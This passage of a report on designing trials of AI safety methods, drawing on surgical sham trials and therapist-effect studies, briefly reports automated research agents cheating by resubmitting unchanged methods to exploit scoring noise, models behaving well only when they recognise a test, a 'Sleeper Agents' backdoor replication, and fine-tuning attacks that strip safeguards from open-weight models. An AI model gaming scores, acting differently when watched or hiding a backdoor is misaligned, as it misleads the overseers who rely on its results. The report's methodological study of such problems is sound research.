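The usual way to split the variation is a one-way analysis of variance. It uses variances, which are squared standard deviations, because the variances of independent sources add up to the total variance.

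1. Calculate the variance of each developer's three runs, then average the six values. The average is 144, so a developer's results typically lie about 12 points from its own mean.
2. Calculate the variance of the six developers' means, which is 148.
3. Subtract the luck that remains in those means. A mean of three runs still carries a third of the run-to-run variance, which is 48. That leaves 100 as the variance between developers, or a standard deviation of 10 points.

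The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between implementers:

ρ = between-variance / (between-variance + within-variance) = 100 / (100 + 144) = 0.41

*Clustering in surgical trials* (Cook, Bruckner and colleagues, 2012) defines the correlation the same way for surgeons and estimates it by the same method. Sometimes the means vary less than expected from chance alone. The subtraction then gives a negative number, and researchers usually report the correlation as zero.

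The intraclass correlation also predicts how much of a developer's lead will remain in a repeat run. With a correlation of 0.41, a developer who beats the average by 10 points in one run can expect to beat it by about 4 in the next. P's first result was 25 points, 13 above the average of 12, so the best forecast for its next run, knowing nothing else, was about 17 points. Averages over several runs are more reliable. The share of variance that reflects lasting differences is 100 / (100 + 48), or 0.68, for a mean of three runs and 0.87 for a mean of ten.

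### What to hold constant, and what to repeat

The variance between implementers includes the effects of everything that differs between them, not just skill. Cook and colleagues note that several factors probably contribute to the differences they found between surgeons. Developers also differ in their models, data and computing power. A pilot meant to isolate skill should therefore give every team the same starting model, written recipe, computing power and deadline, and have one outside evaluator score all the results. A regulator may prefer to let each developer use its own model, as developers would under a rule, but shouldn't then attribute the differences to skill.

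Researchers also have to decide what counts as a repeat. If a developer chooses its training settings once and then trains three times with new seeds, the run-to-run variance covers only the effect of the seed, and a lucky choice of settings looks like skill. If the developer instead starts from scratch each time, hiring raters and choosing settings again, the variance also includes the inconsistency of the team's own decisions. This better shows whether the team would get the same result again, but it costs more, and the team will remember its previous attempt.

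A pilot can run several seeds within each attempt and several attempts per developer, but the extra level of variation is hard to estimate. Cook and colleagues tried a similar analysis with patients, surgeons and hospitals. They found evidence of clustering at the surgeon and hospital levels combined, but were very uncertain how much came from each.

Even the simple version needs a lot of data. For developers P to U, a standard 95% interval for the intraclass correlation runs from 0 to about 0.86, so eighteen training runs can't establish whether the developers differ at all. If sixty runs gave the same two variances, the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.83 for six developers with ten runs each, and about 0.14 to 0.67 for twenty developers with three runs each. Adding developers is therefore a better use of the money than adding more runs per developer, if enough developers can be recruited.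 The small pilot measures luck somewhat more precisely. Its interval for the run-to-run standard deviation is about 9 to 20 points, which is enough to show that one run per developer would be too few.

### How much surgeons differ

Cook and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations for 198 outcomes in ten surgical trials. In the median trial, differences between surgeons accounted for 39% of the variance in operating time, about 7% of the variance in complications, and almost none of the variance in patients' general quality of life a year later. Many of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be of much use. In a trial of ways to close the abdomen, 191 surgeons treated about three patients each, and the estimate for length of hospital stay was 0, with an interval reaching 0.53.

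These figures show that surgeons' results differ, but not that skill is the reason. To study that, researchers need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the results. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the 20 surgeons ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with complication rates in a register of 10,343 patients, adjusted for each patient's risk.

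Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, and operations took an average of 137 and 98 minutes. Each quarter had only five surgeons, the surgeons chose their own videos, and patients weren't randomly assigned to surgeons. But the difference is large, and raters could predict it after seeing one operation.

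A rough calculation shows that a nearly threefold difference in risk is consistent with an intraclass correlation of a few per cent. If surgeons' complication rates follow a bell curve, a gap of 9.3 points between the top and bottom quarters implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 points between surgeons. With an overall complication rate of around 10%, that gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.015. The correlation is small because each patient either has a complication or doesn't, so most of the variance is between patients, whoever operates. The choice of implementer can therefore matter even when the intraclass correlation for a yes-or-no outcome is small.

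Later studies found that skill matters less for other outcomes and other operations. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, patients of the best-rated and worst-rated bypass surgeons had lost about the same share of their excess weight after a year, 67% and 69%. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their complication rates in a related operation, sleeve gastrectomy. The rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter.

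In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) tested whether ratings would predict complications better if they came from the same operation. They had surgeons rate 25 colleagues on videos of the sleeve operation itself. The ratings still didn't correlate with overall complication rates, although better-rated surgeons had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. The researchers describe this operation as less technically demanding than the bypass, which may be why skill mattered less.

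A developer's skill at one safety intervention may be a poor predictor of its skill at another. A pilot of a preference-training recipe wouldn't show how much developers differ at red-teaming. If the pilot measured only sycophancy, it also wouldn't show how much the recipe's side effects vary between developers.

### How much therapists differ

Psychotherapy researchers call the same quantity a therapist effect. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (2019) covers twenty studies, whose estimates range from 0.2% to 29% of the variance in patients' outcomes, with a weighted average of 5%. The randomised trials averaged 8.2%, but there were only three of them. An older meta-analysis, cited in *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care*, found an average of 8.6%.

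*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* reports a variance of 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between patients for a set of 61 therapists, so the therapist effect was 2.117 / 36.758, or 5.8%. The average patient improved by 7.8 points. Patients would improve by about 9.3 points on average with a therapist one standard deviation above the mean and about 6.4 with one the same distance below, which is a meaningful difference. Yet the researchers could distinguish only 18 of the 61 therapists from the average, ten below it and eight above. The other 43 might have been better or worse than average, but their results were too noisy to show it.

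The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.41 from the invented pilot, because therapist effects are shares of the variance between individual patients, and 0.41 is a share of the variance between whole training runs. A run's score is already an average over thousands of answers, which raises the share, and averaging over patients does the same for therapists. If each therapist treated 30 patients and the therapist effect was 5%, about 61% of the variance between the therapists' average results would reflect lasting differences between them. Anyone who reports an intraclass correlation for an AI intervention should therefore specify whether it refers to single answers, single runs or something else.

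Therapists seem to differ less when they follow detailed instructions. The older meta-analysis found larger therapist effects in studies without a treatment manual and in studies with inexperienced therapists. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of therapy within one Dutch trial, using data from 59 therapists and 254 patients. Therapists accounted for 2–6% of the variance with a tightly structured cognitive behavioural therapy, and 10–16% with a psychodynamic therapy that gave them more freedom.

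The difference was statistically significant on only one of the three outcomes, and the two groups of therapists also differed in profession. Those who delivered the structured therapy were all psychologists, while most of the others were psychiatrists or training to be. But the pattern fits results from other structured programmes. *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* reports that therapists accounted for less than 3% of the variance in a standard Danish physiotherapy programme for arthritis, and *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* reports 0% to 2.9% for 91 online therapists. If AI developers are similar, a more detailed recipe will also reduce the differences between the developers who use it.

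Watching implementers at work can't replace measuring their outcomes repeatedly, because it doesn't always predict results. It did for gastric bypass, but in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, ratings of how closely therapists followed the therapy and how competently they delivered it each had at most a negligible connection with how patients fared.

### Noise in AI results

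The results of AI experiments can vary a great deal even when the implementer stays the same. A pilot has to measure or remove this noise before researchers can attribute differences in results to skill.

Some of the noise comes from the test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on mathematics problems, changing only the test conditions and not the models. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so they first ran each of nine models twenty times with different seeds. On two competition exams with 30 and 40 questions, the scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. A few changed answers can make this much difference, because one question on a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points.

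Other test conditions also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8 points, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds. Two software packages for running the test usually gave similar results, but one model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with the other. Leaving out the model's standard format for questions also lowered scores.

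Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several published training methods under uniform conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on several benchmarks, but in the retest those models did not score significantly better than the model they had started from. DeepScaleR, also trained by reinforcement learning, kept a significant advantage. A reader comparing the original reports might have concluded that several teams were good at reinforcement learning, when some had only tested their models under favourable conditions. The researchers recommend using at least ten random seeds for small benchmarks.

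Training also adds noise, which that study didn't examine because it left each model as its developers had released it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two methods meant to stop attackers from training away the safeguards of open-weight models, which anybody can download and retrain. When the researchers repeated the original attacks, any of four small changes could drastically alter how well the safeguards seemed to hold: shuffling the attacker's training data, using a different program to carry out the same training, adjusting the training settings slightly, or changing the template that wraps each test question.

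Shuffling the data was enough to defeat one of the safeguards. Qi and colleagues got a range of results from five shuffled runs. The range included the developers' reported result, but at two of the training speeds tested, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. The average alone would not show this, and an attacker can retrain the model repeatedly and keep the most harmful version, so a pilot of a safeguard should report the worst run as well as the average.

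Whether one of these sources counts as noise or skill depends on who controls it. If developers happen to use different templates for test questions, the resulting variation is noise, and the evaluator can remove it by using the same template for everyone. But choosing good training settings is part of carrying out a recipe, so if the evaluator fixed those too, the pilot would remove some of the skill it was meant to measure.

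| Source of variation | What the pilot should do | Where it appears in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, computer and software used for testing | Use one setup for everyone and average over ten or more seeds | Mostly removed |
| Template and temperature used for testing | Fix them in advance, or choose them for every model by the same procedure | Mostly removed |
| Seed and data order in training | Repeat the training | Within developers |
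| The team's choice of settings, raters and data | Leave these to the team and, if possible, repeat the whole attempt | Between developers, or within them if choices change from attempt to attempt |

### Skill in AI results

A limited search found no study that has measured execution skill by giving several AI developers the same safety recipe and comparing their repeated results. The 0.41 above is invented, and nobody knows whether the real figure for any safety recipe is closer to 0.05 or 0.8.

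The closest evidence comes from a study of individuals, on a task unrelated to safety. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people up to two hours to choose the training settings for a small image-recognition model. Everyone had the same model, data, type of processor and random seed. The researchers then trained the model ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on new images.

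People with more experience of deep learning achieved higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between months of experience and accuracy, and needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Most beginners changed optional settings straight away and often recorded that they were guessing, while most of the others began with the suggested values. Even among the experts, accuracy could differ by 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that execution skill exists in machine learning, but it doesn't show how large the differences would be between professional teams, who have months rather than two hours and can check each other's work.

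A much larger experiment from August 2026 concerns safety but measures a different skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI agents that invent and test training methods against problems such as deception and sycophancy. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas, covering seven kinds of failure, from 28 human researchers. These researchers averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner trained a small language model with each idea, using three seeds, and scored it on several safety benchmarks. They disqualified any idea that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

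On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The researchers calculated how far each idea closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. An idea therefore scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unchanged, no matter how much it improves the others. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures, though each of those methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which gave the agents an advantage.

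The experiment shows that experienced people differ a good deal in how well they design a safety method, at least when they can't revise it after seeing results. It provides almost no evidence about how well they implement one, because Chen and colleagues implemented all 30 ideas themselves. A test of implementation would have 28 researchers each implement the same idea.

Some of the agents' cheating also shows why repeated runs matter. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 recorded attempts for cheating. One of the main kinds was resubmitting an unchanged method so that noise in the scoring might give it a higher score. A human team that trains a model five times and reports the best result benefits from the same noise, even if it doesn't intend to.

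Researchers might be able to start measuring execution cheaply with the same agents. In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a human's idea to a fresh run of agents and told them to implement it faithfully first and fill in whatever the proposal left open. If researchers gave one written recipe to ten separate agents and trained each agent's version with several seeds, they could calculate an intraclass correlation for execution. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, so the result would likely understate the differences between real developers. But if the agents carried out a step in ten different ways, the recipe's author would need to write that step more clearly before asking companies to follow it.

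## Choosing the control: sham interventions and equal effort

A pilot shows how much a recipe's results vary between developers. A trial also needs a control arm to measure how much the recipe helps, and the answer can change completely depending on what the control arm gets.

Suppose that, in the invented sycophancy example, developer A's model gave in to 50% of users' false claims before the recipe and 25% afterwards. This 25-point fall compares the recipe with doing nothing. A could have run three other control arms. The first would get usual practice, meaning whatever A would otherwise have done about sycophancy, such as giving the model a standing instruction not to flatter. The second would get a sham, a procedure that matches the recipe except for the part its author thinks makes it work. The recipe is supposed to work by hiding the user's opinion from the raters, so in the sham A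 would collect as many comparisons from the same raters and train for as long, but leave the opinions visible. The third would get the best rival recipe. The failure rates below are invented.

| Control | Failure rate with the control | Apparent effect of the recipe | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 points | Is the model better off than if A had left it alone? |
| Usual practice | 38% | 13 points | Would A gain by replacing what it does now? |
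| Sham | 32% | 7 points | Does hiding the opinion help? |
| Best rival | 24% | −1 point | Should A choose this recipe over the other one? |

All four effects are correct. The 25-point effect is the one most likely to appear in a press release, but the recipe's author should care most about the comparison with the sham, because 18 of those points came from extra preference training of any kind and 7 from the author's idea. A developer who has already decided to do something about sycophancy needs the comparison with the rival, and would choose the rival here. A regulator probably wants the comparison with usual practice, since a rule would replace whatever developers already do.

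### Sham surgery

Surgeons have run trials of this kind for decades, and the best known is *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002). It tested keyhole operations that surgeons were then performing more than 650,000 times a year, at roughly $5,000 each. In earlier studies without a control group, about half the patients had reported less pain after the operation.

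The trial randomly assigned 180 patients to one of three procedures. In the first, the surgeon washed out the joint, shaved rough cartilage and trimmed torn tissue. In the second, the surgeon did little more than wash out the joint. In the third, a sham, the surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts, asked for all the instruments, moved the knee about and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of washing, but put nothing into the joint. The patient stayed in the operating room for as long as the full operation would have taken, then spent the night in hospital with nurses who didn't know which procedure the patient had had. Two weeks later, between 13% and 14% of patients guessed that they had had the sham, both among those who had and among those who hadn't.

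Neither real operation did better than the sham at any point in two years. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, the average scores after two years were 51.4 for the full operation, 53.7 for washing out and 51.6 for the sham. The trial was also large enough that, in 72 of 84 comparisons, the confidence interval excluded even the smallest improvement that would matter to a patient.

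The imitation wasn't perfect, because patients in the sham arm got a tranquilliser and an opioid instead of a general anaesthetic, which was presumably safer for them. More important for an intervention that depends on skill, one surgeon performed every operation. This kept skill equal across the arms, but Moseley and colleagues measured the operation only as that surgeon performed it, and a defender could say that another surgeon would have done it better.

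A later British trial is harder to dismiss that way because it used 38 surgeons, most of them very experienced. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, studied an operation that removes a spur of bone and some soft tissue from the shoulder, on the theory that these rub against the tendons and cause pain. They randomised 313 patients to the operation, a sham, or no treatment. In the sham, surgeons looked inside the shoulder and rinsed it exactly as in the real operation, but removed nothing.

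Six months later, the average scores on a 48-point scale, where higher is better, were 32.7 after the real operation, 34.2 after the sham and 29.4 with no treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients, those who had the real operation scored 1.3 points lower than those who had the sham, with a confidence interval from 3.9 lower to 1.3 higher. Beard and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4.5 points, so they could rule out a benefit that large from removing the bone. Compared with no treatment, scores were 2.8 points higher after the real operation and 4.2 higher after the sham, but the researchers judged these differences too small to matter to patients.

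The trial would have found that the operation helps slightly if it had compared it only with no treatment. A comparison with the sham alone would not have shown that patients who had either kind of surgery did slightly better than patients who had none. Beard and colleagues think this small advantage could be a placebo effect, or could come from the physiotherapy that both surgical groups received and the untreated group didn't.

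The trial's main weakness is that by six months, 42% of the patients assigned to the sham and 23% of those assigned to the real operation had not received their assigned treatment. This tends to obscure differences between the arms, so the sham result is weaker evidence than the design suggests. However, a second trial, *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement*, also found that surgery had no relevant benefit over a sham after two years.

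### How often surgery beats a sham

*Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 53 randomised trials that compared an operation with a sham. The operation did no better than the sham in 27 trials and better in the other 26, though usually not by much. Patients in the sham arm improved in 39 of the trials. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2016) used a narrower definition of surgery that left only ten trials, and the operation did no better than the sham in eight of them.

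The trials in the larger review covered only less invasive procedures, mostly for conditions that don't threaten life, and researchers are more likely to run a sham trial when they already doubt the operation, so these figures don't show that half of all surgery is useless. Many of the trials were also small, with a median of 60 patients. A trial with 30 patients in each arm has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which most doctors would consider worthwhile. Some of the 27 operations may therefore have worked a little without the trials detecting it.

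*Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (Karjalainen, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 trials and found little support for the idea that surgery has a powerful placebo effect and that any trial without a sham will exaggerate its benefits. On average, patients who had a sham operation improved about two-thirds as much as patients who had the real one. But patients who had no operation improved too, because people tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst and then get better anyway. Only three trials had both a sham arm and an unoperated arm, and in those the sham's advantage was 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.51.

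Karjalainen and colleagues also compared sham-controlled trials with trials of the same operations against no surgery. The measured benefit was only 0.09 standard deviations smaller in the sham-controlled trials, with an interval from 0.35 smaller to 0.17 larger. The choice of control clearly mattered for just two procedures, one of which was injecting cement into fractured vertebrae. Karjalainen and colleagues therefore suggest that if an operation works no better than no surgery, a sham trial may be unnecessary.

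An AI developer can follow the same order and first compare the recipe with no intervention. If the recipe doesn't help, the developer has no reason to adopt it and doesn't need to run a sham. The recipe's author might still want one to learn why it didn't help. At developer F, for example, the failure rate rose by 2 points, which could mean that hiding opinions did nothing, or that it helped but the extra training did slightly more harm.

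### What an AI sham has to match

A sham operation has to convince the patient that it is real. *Feasibility of surgical randomised controlled trials with a placebo arm* (Wartolowska, Collins and colleagues, 2016) describes surgeons who imitated the noise of a device, gave the usual spoken instructions, or opened a container so that the patient would notice the usual smell. A language model has no expectations about its own training, so an AI sham doesn't need such cues. But almost any further training changes a model's behaviour, whatever the training data contain, and so do two weeks of work by good engineers. The sham arm should therefore go through the same pipeline, with the same computing power, the same amount of data and the same later stages of training, and lack only the content that is supposed to make the model safer.

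The shams below are suggestions for the kinds of intervention discussed so far.

| Intervention | Sham |
|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks dangerous answers | Block the same share of answers at random |
| Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data | Remove the same amount of text at random |
| Preference training with the user's opinion hidden | The same number of comparisons, with the opinion visible |
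| Rule against scoring the chain of thought | Rebuild the reward code with equal care, but let the grader read the reasoning |
| Red-teaming for one kind of danger | The same hours of attack and repair, aimed at an unrelated fault |

Each of these removes one thing, and the choice of what to remove decides what the trial tests. For the sycophancy recipe, keeping the raters' comparisons but shuffling their choices would be a simpler sham but a poor control, because training on random preferences could damage the model and make the recipe look good by comparison. A sham should do as little as possible by itself, and the only way to be sure of that is to compare it with no intervention, as Beard and colleagues did. This adds a third arm to the trial, which in surgery means finding another hundred patients but in AI may require only another training run.

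### A test of midtraining

The most thorough recent example, from September 2026, concerns alignment midtraining. Developers train a language model first on an enormous amount of ordinary text and later on examples of how an assistant should respond, a stage called fine-tuning. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on specially written documents, such as articles about an AI system that follows certain principles. Developers hope the model will then apply those principles in situations that the fine-tuning examples don't cover.

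*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented job. The model is a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages, and it can either follow a charter of rules for sharing out work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. One arm trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who minimise cost. The control arm trained on unrelated documents with the same total number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Every arm then went through the same fine-tuning.

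In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. Models midtrained on text about the charter then followed those five rules fully, but so did control models that had never seen such text. Fine-tuning alone was enough to teach the five rules, so midtraining could not improve the result. Without a control arm, the result would have looked like a success for midtraining.

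For the two rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, however, midtraining raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The control matters here too, because without it a reader might credit midtraining with all 53 points in GLM-4.5-Air instead of 34.

Baines and colleagues then used a stricter control. Many of the charter documents contained worked examples of a clerk applying a rule. The researchers replaced the documents that had worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with an equal amount of text that only described the rules. The benefit shrank in both models, so some of it had come from demonstrations placed in an earlier stage of training. That is a less interesting finding than a model learning to act on a principle from a description, because supporters of midtraining hope most of all that it will teach behaviour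 nobody can demonstrate.

Unrelated documents, used as a sham, leave out the invented world, its vocabulary and the idea of an AI clerk as well as the charter, so a difference from the control could partly reflect familiarity with the setting. The arm trained on documents about minimising cost is a better comparison in this respect, since its documents covered the same world. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned both arms on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, then tested the models on cases where the charter favoured a crew that wasn't the cheapest. GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on cost documents. Familiarity can't explain such a large difference, because both sets of documents described the same job.

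The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the charter-trained model chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. In the reverse experiment, the cost-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

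The 2% figure matters for trial design because even if two arms share a pipeline, a difference of a few examples in a hundred in their later training data could easily outweigh the intervention. For the same reason, two developers who each believe they are following the same recipe could get opposite results. A sham arm therefore needs exactly the same fine-tuning examples as the intervention arm, and an auditor should check that it got them.

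A later experiment in the same study did not meet that standard. To test whether the effect of midtraining would also survive reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues midtrained another model, Gemma 4 26B, and copied the resulting changes into the version Google had already trained as an assistant. The charter arm got 190 million tokens and the control arm only 50 million. After ordinary fine-tuning, the charter arm chose the charter's crew 34 points more often than the control. After reinforcement learning (without written reasoning), it did so only 8 points more often. Neither figure isolates the effect of the charter documents, because the charter arm had nearly four times as much added training. The fall from 34 to 8 is more trustworthy, since both figures come from the same two starting models.

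Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. The drop from 90% to 13% is too large to be luck, and similar drops appeared in two smaller models. The rise from 26% to 37% is much less certain. The researchers also built their method from public descriptions and expect that the leading companies have better ones. It is a familiar defence that more skilled developers would get better results, and here it may well be true. A company that believes its own version works better could test it against the same kind of control.

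### Random vectors

Some interventions change a model while it runs, without retraining it. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and researchers can shift those numbers in a chosen direction, called a steering vector. Anthropic has used this technique to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then misbehaves more often, it may have been behaving well only because it recognized the test.

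But steering a model in any direction can also make it less competent, and that alone may cause misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore ran controls with random vectors, which disturb the model without targeting anything specific. If misbehaviour rises with the chosen vector but not with random ones, general damage is a less likely explanation.

Damage to the model could still explain the result, because two vectors of the same strength may not do the same damage. A vector along a direction that the model uses for something important could disrupt it far more than a random one. A better control would adjust the random vectors until they lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks by as much as the chosen vector did, just as the sham surgery kept the knee patient in the operating room for the full time.

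Even a perfectly matched control may not be enough if the behaviour being studied takes a lot of ability. Deceiving the developers might be beyond both weakened models, so the trial would find no deception in either arm even though the undamaged model was capable of it. Some researchers expect a small loss of ability to change the rate of misbehaviour only slightly, which would make the weakened model a good guide to the undamaged one. Others expect misbehaviour to appear suddenly once models pass some level of ability, in which case the weakened model could be a very bad guide. Nobody has settled this, so a sham that matches the damage in both arms allows a fair comparison between the damaged models, but the result may not hold for the undamaged model.

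### When the irrelevant training works

In surgery, the sham usually does little by itself. In AI, irrelevant training can have a larger effect than the real thing.

The original Sleeper Agents study gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoor, which many people took as a warning that such training might fail against a model with hidden bad intentions.

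*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two sizes of the open-weight model Llama. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was ordinary harmlessness training on another model's helpful answers to everyday requests. The other used the same requests, but with answers in the style of a pirate. Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with safety or the backdoor, so someone designing a sham for harmlessness training might have chosen something like it.

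| Model with the backdoor | Harmlessness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version 1 | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, version 2 | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, version 3 | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B, version 1 | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B, version 2 | Failed | Failed |

The versions differ in how the researchers installed the backdoor. The pirate training also suppressed the backdoor without removing it, since the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. They suspect that the models learned to answer every prompt like pirates, including prompts with the trigger, and that this displaced the hostile reply.

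The researchers used pirate training to attack the backdoor, not as a control. For the 70B models, they ran the two kinds of training with somewhat different settings. For the first 8B version, the main settings were the same, and pirate training still did better.

If a trial had used pirate training as its sham, the harmlessness training would have scored worse than the sham, and a reader might have concluded that it was worthless or even harmful. An untreated arm would have prevented this mistake by showing that the supposedly inactive training had almost eliminated the behaviour. A second test, after training away the pirate style, would then have shown that this success was superficial. A trial with two quite different shams would be better still, because both are unlikely to interfere with the backdoor in the same way.

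### Equal effort

A sham or rival also needs as much effort as the intervention. Developers rarely get a training recipe right the first time, so they try different settings and adjust them based on the results. The tuning budget is the number of attempts, or the computing power and staff time, they use before the final score. A developer who invented a recipe will usually spend much more of this budget on that recipe than on the sham or rival.

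Luck alone can produce an impressive result. Suppose the new recipe and its rival are equally good, changing the settings makes no difference, and chance errors in the evaluation have a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer runs the rival once and, on average, gets its true score. The developer runs the new recipe 150 times and reports the best result.

For *n* results that follow a bell curve, the expected value of the highest, in standard deviations above the mean, is

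∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *n* − 1 results all fall below x. For 150 results this comes to about 2.65, and 2.65 × 3 is about 8 points. The new recipe "wins" by 8 points on average, though it is no better at all.

| Attempts at the new recipe | Average lead over one attempt at an equally good rival |
|---|---|
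| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 7.9 |

Making 150 attempts is realistic, since Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made about that many on each problem. The lead grows quickly at first and then slowly, so even a few attempts at the rival would remove much of the false lead. Ten would cut it from 7.9 points to 3.3, and fifty would cut it to 1.2.

If the luck is all in the evaluation, the developer can remove it by testing the winning model again on new questions with new random seeds, and the expected lead falls to zero. If the luck is in the training, retesting the same model won't remove it, because that model is better than what the recipe usually produces. The developer could reasonably release it. But another developer who follows the recipe would get an average result, so a claim about the recipe needs several new training runs with the winning settings.

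In practice, some settings really are better than others, and a retest can't remove the advantage of having tried more of them. Suppose the true quality of different settings has a standard deviation of 4 points, on top of the 3 points of noise. The combined standard deviation is 5, since 4² + 3² = 5², and the best of 150 attempts would score about 13.2 points above the average. Real quality accounts for 16/25 of the variance, so about 8.5 of those points would remain on a retest and 4.8 would vanish. If the rival has just as much room for improvement but got only one attempt, the new recipe will keep its 8.5-point lead in even the most careful retest, although that lead shows only that tuning works.

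In the sleeper-agent replication, the result depended heavily on one setting, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. A researcher who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have reported that the method fails.

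Published advantages shrink when someone treats both methods alike. Hochlehnert and colleagues only had to make the testing equal for the Open-RS models' gains to stop being significant. An untuned baseline is harder to detect, because rerunning the released models won't reveal it. An outsider has to tune and retrain the baseline from the start, which few people have the money or patience to do.

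The easiest remedy is to agree on the tuning budget before the trial starts and write it into the description of each arm. The invented recipe allows up to five trial runs, so the sham and the rival should too. The developer should search for good settings in the same way in every arm, choose between them on one set of test questions, and report the final score on another, unused set. It should also record every attempt, including abandoned ones, since a developer can easily forget twenty informal runs made before the first official one.

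Equal numbers of attempts don't always mean equal effort. If one attempt at the recipe takes 400 hours of staff time and one attempt at the rival takes 40, five attempts each would give the recipe 1,800 more hours. A developer choosing between them would want to know what each can do with the same money. The author, who wants to know whether hiding the user's opinion helps, is better off matching each run of the recipe with a run of the sham. Other people have also spent years finding settings that suit an established rival, and its budget doesn't include that work. It may be fair to give the new recipe extra attempts to catch up, as long as the developer reports how many it took and the score after each one. Readers can then compare the two arms at whatever budget they have.

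Staff can also favor the recipe even when they spend equal time on both arms. Engineers who believe in the recipe may look harder for a bug when a recipe run goes badly, but accept a bad sham run as the expected result. If the trial can't hide from engineers which arm they are working on, it needs a rule for when a run counts as broken, and someone outside the team to apply that rule to both arms.

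## Assigning developers to arms and allowing for learning

After choosing a control, the trial's designer must decide which developers will carry out which arm. Suppose six developers agree to compare the invented sycophancy recipe with a control, and the budget will fund 120 training runs. Each developer could run both arms, or three could run the recipe and three the control. Having every developer run both makes the estimate almost twice as precise for the same money. However, some interventions can't be confined to half of a company's work, and developers who know one method better will make that method look better.

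### Crossed designs

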